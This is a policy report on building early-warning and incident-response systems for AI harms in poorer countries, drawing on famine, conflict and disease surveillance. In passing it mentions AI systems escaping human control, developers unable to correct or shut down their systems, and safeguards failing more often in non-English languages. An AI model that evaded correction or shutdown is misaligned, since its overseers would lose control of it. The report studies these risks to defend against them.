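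The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African non-profit in its second year, is Africa's most active research body on the subject. It publishes the index and runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which does research and training. It also leads the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. The hub's closest work to early warning is a register of AI harms to women and girls, which it is developing in meetings with community organisations, according to the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

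The observatory has also collected data by adding questions to an existing national survey of South Africans instead of running its own. This produced 3,095 interviews. About two-thirds of people had a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to, which is another reason to keep the term out of hotline questions.

Much of Africa's capacity in this area depends on this one organisation. Its researchers led the white paper that proposed an African warning system, and it is a founding partner of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. It has 13 staff, and the Canadian and British governments fund all three of its main projects. Google and Meta have paid for some of its other work. This funding does not show that its research is biased, but much of that capacity could be lost if either government changed its priorities.

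Fifteen organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America launched the Global South Network in February 2026. It plans five projects: tests of AI in many languages, a classification of gender harms to support an incident database, guidelines for government purchasing, methods for evaluating AI, and checks of medical tools. The purchasing guidelines may be the most useful to a ministry that wants to write reporting duties into its contracts. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, a founding partner, warned at the launch that several safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate.

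Latin America has more experience examining particular systems, much of it outside government. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires audited software that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta and, using only the published method, found that the training data was contaminated. Groups such as Derechos Digitales and ITS Rio belong to the new network. Most of this work has been one-off investigations, with nobody monitoring for problems between them.

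Singapore has the strongest public bodies in Southeast Asia. In 2025 it led a test of AI systems in 10 Asia-Pacific languages and nine countries, in which safeguards failed more often in regional languages than in English. Poorer neighbours could reuse the method. The Khazanah Research Institute in Malaysia is a member of the Global South Network, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no published independent audit of a working AI system in Southeast Asia.

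The highest-level body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, eight of them African. Its preliminary report, presented in Geneva in July 2026, found that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources. According to Orembo, its examples include machine translations of "antibiotics" as "insecticides". The panel assesses evidence and does not issue alerts, so national teams can send it findings but can't rely on it for warnings. The ITU launched its own 40-member commission the same month, and Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*, describes the agendas of the various UN bodies as closely overlapping.

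### Has the African AI Safety Institute advanced?

In August 2025, Segun and colleagues proposed an institute that would test models built in Africa, study risks on the continent and set up task teams for problems such as faked content. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. It would work with universities, civil society and regulators in each country, and represent Africa abroad.

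The proposed regional institute under the African Union doesn't seem to have got past the proposal stage. In July 2026 Orembo was still making the case for it, arguing that 54 countries cannot each build their own. The hub in Cape Town does some of the research, but it is a university project with a multi-year grant and no mandate from governments. The African Union has appointed an advisory group on AI, peace and security, and the East African Community has adopted a regional AI fund and coordination framework.

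A continental institute would be worth having for the language tests alone. It would not replace a national team, because it could not make a Zambian operator hand over its records. A fraud desk doesn't need the institute, so a country can start one without waiting for it.

### Do the new institutes examine systems already in use?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the institutions created since 2024 will leave the most consequential AI in poorer countries unexamined. Governments there already use algorithms to allocate welfare, healthcare and farm credit. Researchers have documented 234 in Latin America's public sector alone, and often could not find out who ran them or whether they were still in use. Over ten years, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of working AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast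 Asia.

On this account, the AI safety institutes will not fill the gap, because their mandates concern what frontier models might do, such as helping to make weapons or escaping human control. The mandates do not include monitoring systems after release or measuring their effects on the people they score. Institutes in richer countries have the same limit, but those countries also have other kinds of scrutiny. In much of the Global South, the institutes would be the only source of scrutiny.

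An audit of a childhood alert system in a Latin American country shows what an inspection can find. The system scored 3.9 million children and told local offices which 5 per cent it rated most at risk. Its headline score was 0.94 out of 1 on a measure of how well it ranked children, but at the threshold local offices used, it missed about a quarter of the children whom the state later separated from their families. It was least able to identify migrant children, who are often missing from official records.

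Such separations affected only about 3 children in 1,000. From these figures, the positive predictive value comes out at roughly 4 per cent:

(0.73 × 0.003) ÷ 0.05 = 0.044

About 22 of every 23 flagged children would not have been separated. Some of them may still have needed help, since the state never reaches many children at risk. But a caseworker who had heard only the 0.94 figure would not have known how few flagged children would be separated. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020 to the institutions that had commissioned it, which never released it.

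Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a stake in the conclusion because they write for Eticas, which carries out audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of the auditors' international association. Their count also includes only the audits they could find.

The argument still fits what most of the institutes do. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias, and the hacking tests described earlier are typical of the institute's work. Orembo independently describes the same agenda across the institutes and similarly distinguishes risks in the model from risks in its deployment.

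The claim does not hold for every institution in the current wave. India's proposed database would record harm from systems in use, and Kenya's sandbox supervises working products. Singapore's language tests covered failures that ordinary users would encounter, but they tested models and did not count people harmed.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also treat the *International AI Safety Report* as the institutes' work and criticise it for concentrating on frontier models. But a separate group of experts under Yoshua Bengio wrote it, so it is little evidence of the institutes' mandates. The report covers malfunctions and wider social effects too, and Segun and colleagues used its categories to organise their list of African harms.

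A government that founds an institute can avoid the problem with one clause in the law that gives the institute a duty to examine the AI that public bodies already use and a right to their records. Without that clause, the institute will probably copy foreign institutes and test chatbots. Galdon Clavell and Magaard would rather start with funders, who could make independent evaluation a condition of every grant and loan. The unreleased audit shows the limit of relying on funders, because the institution that prompted it had also paid for the alert system. They therefore want contracts to guarantee, before anyone knows the results, that evaluations will be published.

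### When monitoring turns on critics

Buenos Aires has the best-documented case of a government exceeding its monitoring powers. The city's facial-recognition system, which led to Guillermo Ibarrola's detention, could legally search only for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil-society groups, ODIA and CELS, challenged it in court, and the judge ordered a technical examination. In 2022 the examiners found that operators had run queries on more than 15,000 people not on the list. Press reports at the time said these included politicians, journalists and human-rights campaigners. The court declared the system unconstitutional.

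The system was misused even though its legal purpose was narrow from the start. No one found the misuse in the logs until a court forced someone to read them.

In Kenya, for example, the same thing could happen to a system for detecting AI fakes. During the 2024 protests against a tax bill, people shared a deepfake in which President William Ruto appeared to say he had failed to rule the country. Meanwhile, networks of accounts, some with AI-generated faces, pushed pro-government messages. Tombe and Kilungu report that the government has since been accused of making online critics disappear. The national human rights commission recorded 82 detentions after June 2024, and at least 29 people were still missing in early 2025.

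No evidence links those detentions to AI monitoring. But a working detector would have flagged the Ruto video that June, along with the phone numbers and accounts that shared it. If a ministry had run the detector, it would have had a list of the president's critics. The detector would also have flagged the pro-government networks, but the ministry would have had little reason to publish that.

Governments have begun to build such tools. In 2026 The Gambia opened a national centre that monitors and fact-checks social media posts. Whether it remains a fact-checking service will depend on who is allowed to see the names behind the posts. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence in 35 of the 135 countries that the government had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. More than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition. The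 35 include Germany and Canada, where journalists and courts can uncover such uses. The true number is almost certainly higher, because these uses are harder to detect in countries without that scrutiny. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body.

### Four safeguards and what they cost in detection

**Aggregate data.** Banks and operators can send counts of cases instead of names, which leaves no names for the police to search. However, small clusters become harder to see. Offices often hide any count below 5 to prevent people from being identified. If 12 people in 12 districts report the same new scam script in one week, a table by district would be blank, although the national total is four times the starting threshold of 3. The team should therefore receive national counts for each script as well as district counts for fraud in general.

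This rule delays detection somewhat even with national counts. If reports of a script start at 1 and double every week, a team that can see small numbers will see the count pass the threshold in the third week, with 4 reports, but a team that sees only counts of 5 or more must wait until the fourth week, with 8.

Aggregation also rules out the method described earlier for estimating the reporting rate, which requires matching the operator's victims with the hotline's callers. Scrambling the phone numbers before sharing them is weak protection, because a computer can scramble every possible number and look for matches. It's safer for the auditor to take the hotline list to the operator's office, compare the lists there, and report only the number of matches.

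The law should list the harms that the system covers and the data it may use, and forbid the use of its records to prosecute speech. Any harm not on the list would go undetected until parliament added it, which could take years for a harm that nobody foresaw. To reduce this delay, the law could let the team cover a new harm for 90 days if it announces this publicly.

Barring the team from private messages may lose only a modest amount of information, though it will seem the most limiting restriction because rumours often start there. Tip lines such as India's receive much of the popular content early, from users who choose to forward it.

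**Outside audit.** An auditor, such as the data-protection authority, should regularly read a random sample of the system's search logs and ask staff to justify each search. Suppose 1 search in 100 is improper. The chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one of these is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63 per cent

After three monthly samples it is 95 per cent. At five minutes a search, the audit takes the auditor about one working day a month. It barely reduces detection, unless staff become too nervous to make legitimate searches. Requiring approval before each search would prevent more abuse, but it could delay a fraud warning by days. The audit works only if the auditor chooses the sample and the staff cannot edit the logs.

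The team should publish its monthly counts, every public warning and what came of it, and the number of times the police asked for its data. Whether to publish thresholds is a harder question, but those for errors in public algorithms should be public in advance, because a ministry that can quietly change a threshold after a bad month will be tempted to do so.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that committing to a plan in advance makes a difference. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that 57 per cent of large publicly funded heart trials reported positive results before researchers had to register their plans publicly, and 8 per cent did afterwards. Other things also changed over those years, but a drop that large is hard to explain without registration.

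Fraud thresholds need different treatment because criminals could use published ones to avoid detection. A gang that knows a check starts after 3 reports of one script can change its script after every second victim. The team can give these thresholds to the auditor instead and publish them after replacing them. It should also keep the names of reporting banks out of what it publishes, so that the banks keep reporting. Details of how a scam works can wait a few weeks while the banks fix the weakness it exploits, but the warning to the public should go out at once.

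## From warning to action

An early-warning system can detect a danger in time and still fail because nobody acts on the warning. Famine and conflict monitoring has had this problem for decades. Its failures suggest what a system for AI threats would need to have in place before its first alert.

### Somalia, 2011

In 2010 a UN food-security unit and FEWS NET, a network that the American government funds (but interrupted in 2025), were watching for famine in Somalia. FEWS NET forecast poor rains in August 2010. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) quotes its warning that herding families in the south and centre were likely to become "extremely food insecure". A specific warning of famine followed in March 2011, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). The UN declared famine on 20 July 2011.

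*Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings in those 11 months. Funding barely rose during that time. By 20 July 2011 donors had given $309 million for Somalia that year, and a month later the total was $625 million. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) estimates that about 258,000 people died.

Donors were waiting for a famine declaration, which is a lagging indicator. The famine thresholds that FEWS NET (2012) lists include acute malnutrition above 30 per cent and more than 2 deaths a day per 10,000 people. In a district of 100,000 people, more than 20 people must be dying every day before anyone can make the declaration that releases the money.

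Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and warning bodies to find out why. In the agencies, regional staff saw the warnings but headquarters made the decisions, and often nobody knew who at headquarters was responsible. Staff emailed warnings to managers who might receive more than 100 messages a day. In one agency, national staff held back because they feared overspending their budget, although the agency's rules would have covered them.

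Donor officials had a different problem, because paying for a response to a famine that never came would visibly waste public money, while the blame for paying late would be shared with everyone else. The Australian government's evaluation, DFAT's *The Australian response*, adds that Somalia had been "bad" before without a famine, and that the warnings were technical and expressed as probabilities.

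Bailey thinks politics mattered more than any of this. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the worst-hit areas, and American counter-terrorism law made aid workers afraid of prosecution for working there. Funding for the south and centre fell by half between 2008 and 2011. The World Food Programme pulled out in January 2010, and al Shabaab then banned it. Agencies did not ask for more money before July because they thought donors would refuse.

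Seal and Bailey conclude that a timely response needs agencies on the ground, access to the people affected, money, the capacity to work at the necessary scale, and legal protection. Earlier money would therefore not have reached everyone, but it could have reached some people, since Médecins Sans Frontières and the Red Cross kept working in al Shabaab's territory. Bailey wrote or co-wrote both analyses, so they count as one opinion, but the funding figures don't depend on that opinion.

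Designers of AI warning systems are more likely to forget legal protection than any other condition for acting on a warning. A bank clerk may be sued for freezing an account because of a warning that turns out to be false, so she will hesitate unless the law protects her.

### CEWARN and the wrong recipient

The Horn of Africa also has a conflict-warning system, CEWARN, which the eight-member regional bloc IGAD set up in 2002. It first covered cross-border violence between herding communities, a focus that IGAD's *CEWARN Strategy Framework* (2020) describes as a starting point for later expansion. Field monitors send in reports, and each country has a national unit. According to IGAD's *CEWARN*, the mandate is to share and analyse information and formulate response options. Governments decide whether to adopt any of them.

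The Better Evidence Project credits CEWARN with having "demonstrably reduced armed conflict" in the region. Nine years after CEWARN was founded, however, Ibrahim Farah found some successes in local conflicts but called it largely reactive and absent from high-level politics. Both could be right, since a local peace committee can act on news of a planned cattle raid within a day, and neither government has much reason to interfere.

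Warnings about larger conflicts reach policymakers slowly. On 18–20 December 2025, the heads of six national units met in Machakos, Kenya, to refine the conflict scenarios for 2025/2026. They planned to send the scenarios to CEWARN's senior policy body, a committee of permanent secretaries, in 2026 (CEWARN, 2025), when part of the period covered would already be over.

The recipients are a harder problem than the delay. Polity's *High expectations* (2024) notes that systems of this kind send their confidential reports mainly to high-level political leaders. Those leaders may be parties to the conflict. In April 2023, war broke out in Sudan, an IGAD member, between forces led by two generals, the head of state and his deputy. Any warning sent to the top of the Sudanese government would have gone to the men about to fight. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can rarely check who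 knew what.

A warning about a faked election recording could easily go to a minister whose party benefits from the fake. Every such warning should go to at least two recipients with different interests, one of whom should be able to publish it.

### What connects a warning to a response

Each warning needs a named recipient. Bailey recommends that organisations identify who makes each decision, record the decision and justify it. In practice this means one duty officer, one deputy and a log. The log should include decisions to do nothing, so that officials cannot ignore a warning without giving a reason.

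The recipient of a warning also needs an action that others have agreed to beforehand. *EW-EA for Increased Resilience of Livelihoods in the IGAD Region* describes a trigger as something that sets off a pre-set action, which may be a full response or only a closer look. The table shows possible escalating actions against cloned-voice fraud, using invented sums.

| Level | Evidence | Who decides | Action | Money agreed beforehand |
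|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 3 reports of one new script in a week | Analyst on duty | Ring the people who reported it; ask operators for similar cases | Staff time |
| Warn | 2 unconnected cases confirmed | Head of the fraud desk, alone | Radio and text warnings in the affected districts | Up to $2,000 per warning |
| Hold | Operators identify the receiving accounts | Central bank's duty officer | Hold transfers from those accounts for 48 hours | Compensation for customers held by mistake |
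| Limit | Losses keep rising after a week of warnings and holds | Governor | Limit all transfers for a week | None; traders might lose $300,000 |

Junior staff should make decisions that are cheap and easy to reverse. If the governor had to approve every radio warning, the system would have a smaller version of Somalia's problem.

The trigger should release money automatically. Seal and Bailey suggest funds that pay out at agreed warning levels, so that agencies don't have to wait for a political decision. Auditors should judge such a fund by the year, because an official whose warnings are judged one at a time will soon stop broadcasting them. Suppose a fraud desk broadcasts ten warnings at $2,000 each, and a quarter of them are real. Seven or eight will look like waste. But if each real warning saves listeners $40,000, the $20,000 spent will on average have saved $100,000.

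People also have to understand the warning. Warnings in the Horn of Africa are often too generic to prompt early action, particularly for groups such as disabled people and people in camps, according to the Intra-ACP Disaster Risk Reduction Programme. "AI-enabled impersonation is increasing" is also too generic. A useful warning tells a listener that a caller may imitate her son's voice and ask for money, and that she should hang up and call her son's own number. A native speaker should write and record the warning in each language instead of translating an English text. Playing the recording to ten market traders first would show whether they know what to do.

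### The 7-1-7 target

Outbreak control has a simple way to measure whether warnings lead to action. Under the 7-1-7 target, a country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the public health authorities within 1 day of detecting it, and complete the first response within 7 days of notifying them. The first response consists of seven actions, including sending out investigators, getting laboratory confirmation and informing the public.

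In a 2023 paper, Bochner and colleagues applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Countries met the detection target in 54 per cent of events, the notification target in 71 per cent and the response target in 49 per cent. Only 11 events, or 27 per cent, met all three. Notification, which had the highest rate, needs little more than a phone call and a known number.

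The study covered only past events that somebody had detected, so the true record is probably worse. It also doesn't show that faster responses saved lives, though that is a fair assumption for an infectious disease. The target is mainly useful for showing each country which step is slow. After every event, a team writes down four dates and asks what caused the longest gap between them.

An AI version could use the same four dates. Its limits would have to differ by threat, because a scam can empty an account in minutes, while a faulty welfare system does damage over months. The figures below are starting guesses.

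| | Outbreak | Cloned-voice fraud | Election recording | Wrongful benefit cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case to detection | 7 days | 7 days | 12 hours | 30 days |
| Detection to notifying the person who decides | 1 day | 1 day | 2 hours | 7 days |
| Notification to completed first response | 7 days | 2 days | 8 hours | 14 days |

In July 2022, officials in Telangana were still rechecking cancelled food cards, about three years after the last cancellations. Nobody had set them a deadline.

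Staff can identify the date of the first case only in hindsight, so they have to go back and look for it. A team could also appear to do well by counting only the threats it noticed. Reporting the number of events beside the percentages would make such selective counting harder to hide.

### What a poorer country can actually do

Public alerts are the fastest option and need no permission from abroad. Blocks by banks and telecoms companies are the next fastest, if the law allows them. Where banks must wait weeks for a court order to block a transfer, parliament could let them hold a suspicious one for 48 hours and go to court afterwards. A mistaken two-day hold does limited harm, and the customer can claim compensation.

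A ministry can also stop using its own software. It can suspend automatic benefit cut-offs without the developer's agreement, but the contract should state that it can do so without a penalty, and the office must still be able to process claims by hand. Some people who are not entitled to the benefit will keep it during the pause, but this usually does much less harm than families going hungry.

Requests to platforms are the least dependable option. In 2023 Internews, a media-support charity, reviewed Meta's "trusted partner" scheme, which gives organisations selected by Meta a special channel for reporting dangerous posts. Partners in Ukraine received answers within 72 hours, while reports from Ethiopia about the Tigray war could go unanswered for months. Meta replied that the sample, about two dozen partners, was too small to represent the scheme, but the contrast is hard to explain by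 sample size alone.

There is less evidence on AI companies, and there seem to be no published figures on how quickly they respond to governments in poorer countries. An American case gives an idea of the fastest response these governments can expect. In January 2024, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs suspended the account behind a faked call from President Biden about five days after the call went out. OpenAI reported on the Ghanaian election comments more than two months after the vote, although it may have closed the accounts sooner.

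A country can collect its own evidence by sending each company a genuine report every month and recording how long the company takes to reply. The country would then know before an election which companies reply, and could publish the list.

Other states can help with skills more easily than with enforcement. A small country without an audio laboratory could arrange in advance for a foreign university to examine recordings at short notice. The experts consulted for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues) thought that countries could cooperate soonest on incident reporting, training and shared categories of risk, none of which requires sharing sensitive details. The African Union has a regional AI framework on which to build this cooperation, but Latin America does not.

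### When an incident should go international

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a flowchart for deciding when an incident needs other countries' help. It has eight criteria and three possible results: escalate, send other countries an alert, or discard.

The first two questions are whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether it is in scope. Three situations then lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt yet:

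- an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained;
- a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct its system or shut it down.

For anything else, the assessor looks for related incidents within a set period and judges them together. The period is about 30 days for incidents with the same technical source, such as one model, 60 days for the same kind of use or victim, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. The incident escalates if the harm reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale. Below level 4, it can still escalate if it is spreading across borders or has done permanent damage that affects other countries. A serious near miss that could recur elsewhere leads to an alert.

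Gomez and colleagues tested the flowchart on ten real incidents. Five qualified for escalation, including a spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude and the sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Two qualified for alerts, including an exposed database from which researchers obtained 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents in under three minutes. The flowchart discarded the other three: an alleged ricin plot in India, the Israeli army's targeting software, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada.

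The test exposed problems in the flowchart. Gomez and colleagues write that they exclude no domain, yet they discarded the targeting software because it was military. They also give two incompatible explanations for the Grok result, the combined severity of all the images and their spread across borders. They sorted the incidents themselves, and other assessors might well have sorted them differently.

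Their account of where incidents go undetected is more convincing. Laws in the EU and California mostly require confirmed harm before a company must report, but a company whose model weights are stolen cannot see what the thief does with them. Those laws also assess incidents one at a time, so they miss harms that are serious only in combination. Some definitions are too legalistic to apply quickly, such as the infringement of obligations meant to protect fundamental rights.

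Ongoing harms are also hard to handle because they have no clear start date. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A harm like that is always international, so a rule based on international spread would keep it permanently escalated. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) suggests agreeing on a baseline rate and escalating when the rate changes.

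For poorer countries, the worst gap is in the evidence. The incident databases rely on English-language news, so a harm that affects Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia may appear to affect only one of them, or none. The flowchart includes a question about whether the affected country has enough capacity to respond, which matters most to Malawi, but the written rule for combining the answers does not use the answer to that question. The paper also does not specify who would receive an escalated incident.

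### Plans that nobody has tried

Thirty-six experts from 12 countries discussed serious AI incidents behind closed doors on 4 December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, which met in London that year. The Future Society's summary of the session, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, reports that response capacity "exists on paper only". Many organisations have plans but have not tested them, and their staff have forgotten the training or never had it. Incidents come to light late, mostly through journalists, social media and lawsuits. Regulators with enforcement powers lack the expertise of AI safety institutes, which have no such powers.

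The summary recommends regular drills, named leaders, and emergency powers with set thresholds for their use. It states that these ideas had notable support among participants but not consensus. Machado, who works for The Future Society, also co-wrote the escalation paper, so the two documents are not fully independent.

Drills are the best of these recommendations for a poor country because they are cheap. A four-hour drill for eight people paid $10 an hour costs $320. Emergency powers carry more risk, since a government that has shut down the internet during protests could use them to do it again. A law could require the government to publish any emergency order and make the order expire after 72 hours.

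### A faked recording two days before an election

The following case is invented and could serve as the script for a drill. Slovakia had a similar case in September 2023, when a faked recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote spread two days before the election. Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage during those 48 hours, which made the recording harder to rebut.

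Suppose polls open at 6:00 on Thursday. At 7:10 on Tuesday, a shopkeeper sends the fact-checkers' tip line a forwarded 40-second voice note in which a candidate seems to promise to drive out an ethnic group. One credible copy is enough to start a check this close to a vote, so the fact-checker on duty saves the file without the shopkeeper's number and wakes a colleague.

By 8:30 she has called the election commission's duty officer and a contact in each district's peace committee. She asks radio stations not to play the clip until they hear from her again, and sends the platforms a first report. These steps make sense whether or not the recording is genuine, and they require only phone calls.

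From 9:00, volunteers search for earlier speeches that contain the same phrases, while a phonetician who speaks the language listens for odd joins and wrong vowels. A university abroad also runs detection software, but the result carries little weight because nobody has tested the software in this language. The candidate denies everything, which proves nothing because he would also deny a genuine recording. By 13:00 the tip line has received 60 copies of the recording from nine districts.

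At 14:00 a panel made up of a fact-checker, the phonetician and a retired judge meets by phone. All the main parties accepted the three members months earlier. The volunteers have found a funeral speech from March that matches the clip sentence by sentence, down to the pauses, except for five words. The candidate was also live on the radio when the clip was supposedly made. The panel agrees that the evidence of faking is strong. If its members had disagreed, the panel would have announced that it could not tell and published its findings. If the clip had turned out to be genuine, the panel would have had to announce that too.

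The verdict goes out at 15:00 in five languages, 39 hours before the polls open. Radio stations read it, and the tip line sends it to everyone who forwarded the clip. Text messages go to two million phones in the nine districts at half a cent each, and the $10,000 comes from a fund that needs no further approval. The message explains how the panel reached its verdict and doesn't repeat the threat. If the clip's audience were doubling every three hours, waiting until 9:00 the next morning for a minister's approval would allow six more doublings, or 64 times as many listeners, unless too few people were left to reach.

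The team asks the platforms again to take down public copies, but its plan assumes that no answer will come before the vote. Even the 72-hour wait that Meta's partners in Ukraine could expect would be too long. WhatsApp cannot read private messages, so it could not find copies sent in them anyway.

At 10:00 on Wednesday a peace committee reports threats against two shops. The commission asks the police to protect the shops, and local clergy repeat the verdict in person. A second version of the clip appears at noon. The panel already knows the source speech, so it answers within two hours. The campaign silence begins at midnight, but the election law exempts the panel's verdicts.

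It is unclear whether the case should be escalated internationally under Gomez and colleagues' flowchart. The clip has stayed inside the country and nobody has died, which suggests an alert at most. But companies abroad must act to contain it, which could justify escalation. An official would spend an hour or more arguing about this, so the plan should settle the question beforehand. The simplest answer is to warn neighbouring countries that have elections soon, without requesting anything.

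The following week, the team reconstructs the timeline. The first copy appeared in a village group at 21:10 on Monday. Detection took 10 hours, notification 1 hour 20 minutes, and the response 6 hours 30 minutes. All three were within the limits, but detection was the slowest because nobody was on duty at the tip line overnight. An eight-hour night shift for the last two weeks before a vote, at $10 an hour, would cost $1,120.

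## Building the capacity with little money

The extra night shifts in the election example cost only $1,120 because the tip line, the trained staff and the panel already existed. Setting them up and then funding them each year is harder, especially for a government that has never employed anyone to watch for harm from AI.

### Why overseeing AI looks so expensive

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, February 2026), a brief for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and charities, gives the fullest account of the obstacles. AI assurance means checking whether an AI system can be trusted and telling others the result. Dias interviewed 20 people who do this work in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. They described strict data laws, governments that fear trade retaliation if they regulate foreign companies, and a skills shortage that emigration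 makes worse.

Many also named computing power. Renting processors from Google costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month. Public money is short too. India's initial budget for this kind of work was about $2 million, or about a seventh of a cent per person, and Brazil's was $7 million. Britain's AI safety institute received $65 million in 2025, nearly a dollar per person.

Computing power matters much less to a warning team than to the professional AI testers Dias interviewed. In one of the brief's examples, a Stanford University project tested 30 models on 42 sets of tasks, using 12.2 billion tokens and paying $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone. The Zambian chatbot test described earlier would need about 1/3,400 as many tokens, and answering a hotline needs none. The shortage of skilled people is a more serious problem for a warning team, and disease-control programs have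 decades of experience with it.

### What cheap disease warnings have achieved

In community event-based surveillance, trained residents report unusual illness. Vietnam tried it in four provinces with 6.3 million people. Clara, Do and colleagues (2018) report in *Event-Based Surveillance at Community and Healthcare Facilities, Vietnam, 2016–2017* that the health ministry trained more than 7,000 people, mostly village health workers and volunteers. In nine months, local health stations passed on 2,520 signals, of which district staff confirmed 176, or 7 per cent.

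One village health worker heard that two guests had fallen ill after a wedding meal and rang the health station within half an hour. Investigators found 93 more people affected, and the response began within three hours. On average, districts heard of events within a day, but only 24 of the 43 districts reported their timings, and there were no earlier records for comparison.

Sierra Leone built a larger system during its Ebola epidemic. *Community Event-Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease in Sierra Leone* (Stone, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes 7,142 volunteers covering about 4 million people. The organisers planned to have the system running in two months. It took six, partly because motorbikes and free phone lines arrived late, and by then the epidemic had passed its peak. According to *People-centred surveillance*, a review of such systems, the volunteers raised 12,126 alerts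 between February and September 2015. Only 287 met the definition of a suspected case, and 16 proved to be Ebola. Those 16 were 30 per cent of the 53 cases that routine surveillance recorded over the same months, and they included people with no known link to earlier patients.

After the Ebola epidemic, Sierra Leone extended community-based surveillance to 11 conditions, including measles and cholera-like diarrhoea. Mergenthaler, van den Broek and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility and challenges in sustaining a community based surveillance system*, put the yearly cost of running it nationwide at $4.4 million in 2018 prices, or roughly 60 cents per person in a country of about 7 million. Training took 59 per cent of the money and pay 15 per cent. Reporting got worse where stipends stopped, some workers paid their own motorbike fares to deliver reports, and the system closed in 2019.

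Surveillance that relies on clinics is cheaper. *Cost analysis of an integrated disease surveillance and response system* puts the yearly cost per person at 16 cents in Eritrea, 4 cents in Burkina Faso and 2 cents in Mali, in early-2000s prices.

An Ebola alert system in three health zones of the Democratic Republic of the Congo cost $353,525 over nearly two years, according to *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease*. The system found 804 cases, at about $440 each, and received 242 alerts for every case. Half of the money went to ambulances and fuel for responding to alerts, and telephones cost $175.

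### What carries over to AI

A fraud hotline should also expect that only a small share of alerts will be real, and budget for the time to check them. In Vietnam the share was low partly because some districts asked people to report single cases when the rules called for clusters. It helps a great deal if people send evidence with their reports. In Nigeria, members of the public sent in photographs of suspected tropical diseases, and experts confirmed 75 per cent of 512 reports at $98 per confirmed case, according to *Crowdsourced surveillance for neglected tropical diseases, Nigeria*. A fraud hotline could ask callers to forward the voice note or text message.

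Simple instructions matter too. When evaluators questioned 50 of Sierra Leone's Ebola volunteers, the volunteers remembered on average three of the six events they were supposed to report. Half an hour of training for a mobile-money agent should probably cover at most two or three signs of a scam.

Volunteers with basic phones can be a cheap source of regular reports, as a Red Crescent programme in Somaliland shows. *Community-based surveillance programme evaluation using the platform Nyss* (Jung, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) describes 239 unpaid volunteers who text a short code and immediately get advice in their own language. Volunteers with nothing to report send a weekly message to confirm it, which makes it easy to notice when someone has stopped reporting. In 2021 supervisors passed 328 of 356 alerts to the health ministry, but only 208 of these had a recorded outcome. An AI early-warning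 team could easily fail to record outcomes too, and would then not know which of its warnings were right.

Other parts of the disease-surveillance model don't transfer to AI threats. A volunteer can see a rash, but not that software has wrongly refused someone a pension. Without a recording, a suspected cloned-voice call may never be confirmed the way a laboratory can confirm Ebola. Measles symptoms stay the same, but fraudsters change their scripts after a radio warning, so the team has to rewrite its list of signs every month or two.

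The biggest difference is cost. Sierra Leone had to train thousands of people because illness happens in homes far from any clinic. Fraud victims already have a phone, and their mobile operator already has a record of the payment, so a few people in one office can monitor fraud across a whole country.

### Training people who stay

Field epidemiology programmes train health workers to investigate outbreaks, mostly on the job. *Public health systems strengthening in Africa* reports that 30 people had completed South Africa's programme by 2011, and 24 of them (80 per cent) worked in the country's public health sector. That is encouraging, but the group is small and some had finished only recently. *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa* (Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues, 2010) noted that little evidence had been published on whether graduates of African health programmes stay in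 their countries.

The graduates seem to do the work they were trained for. In Papua New Guinea, 49 of the 75 people who graduated between 2013 and 2019 answered a survey and reported investigating 588 outbreaks, an average of 12 each (*Building public health capacity*). But graduates tend to be concentrated in the capital. In *Field epidemiology training in Tunisia*, Charaa, Letaief and colleagues (2026) counted 103 people trained since 2018. The country had 0.83 intermediate-level graduates per 200,000 people, against a target of one, and only 0.57 outside the national offices.

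AI specialists will be harder to keep. Okolo (2024), in *Examining AI in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, cites an estimate that 42 per cent of the world's top AI researchers have moved abroad for work. A warning team doesn't need top researchers, and a fraud investigator trained to use a threshold table gets fewer job offers from abroad. But if each member of a three-person team had a one-in-five chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing at least one would be 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). The team should write down its routine and train a fourth person who can step in, perhaps someone at the central bank.

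### The smallest system that would work

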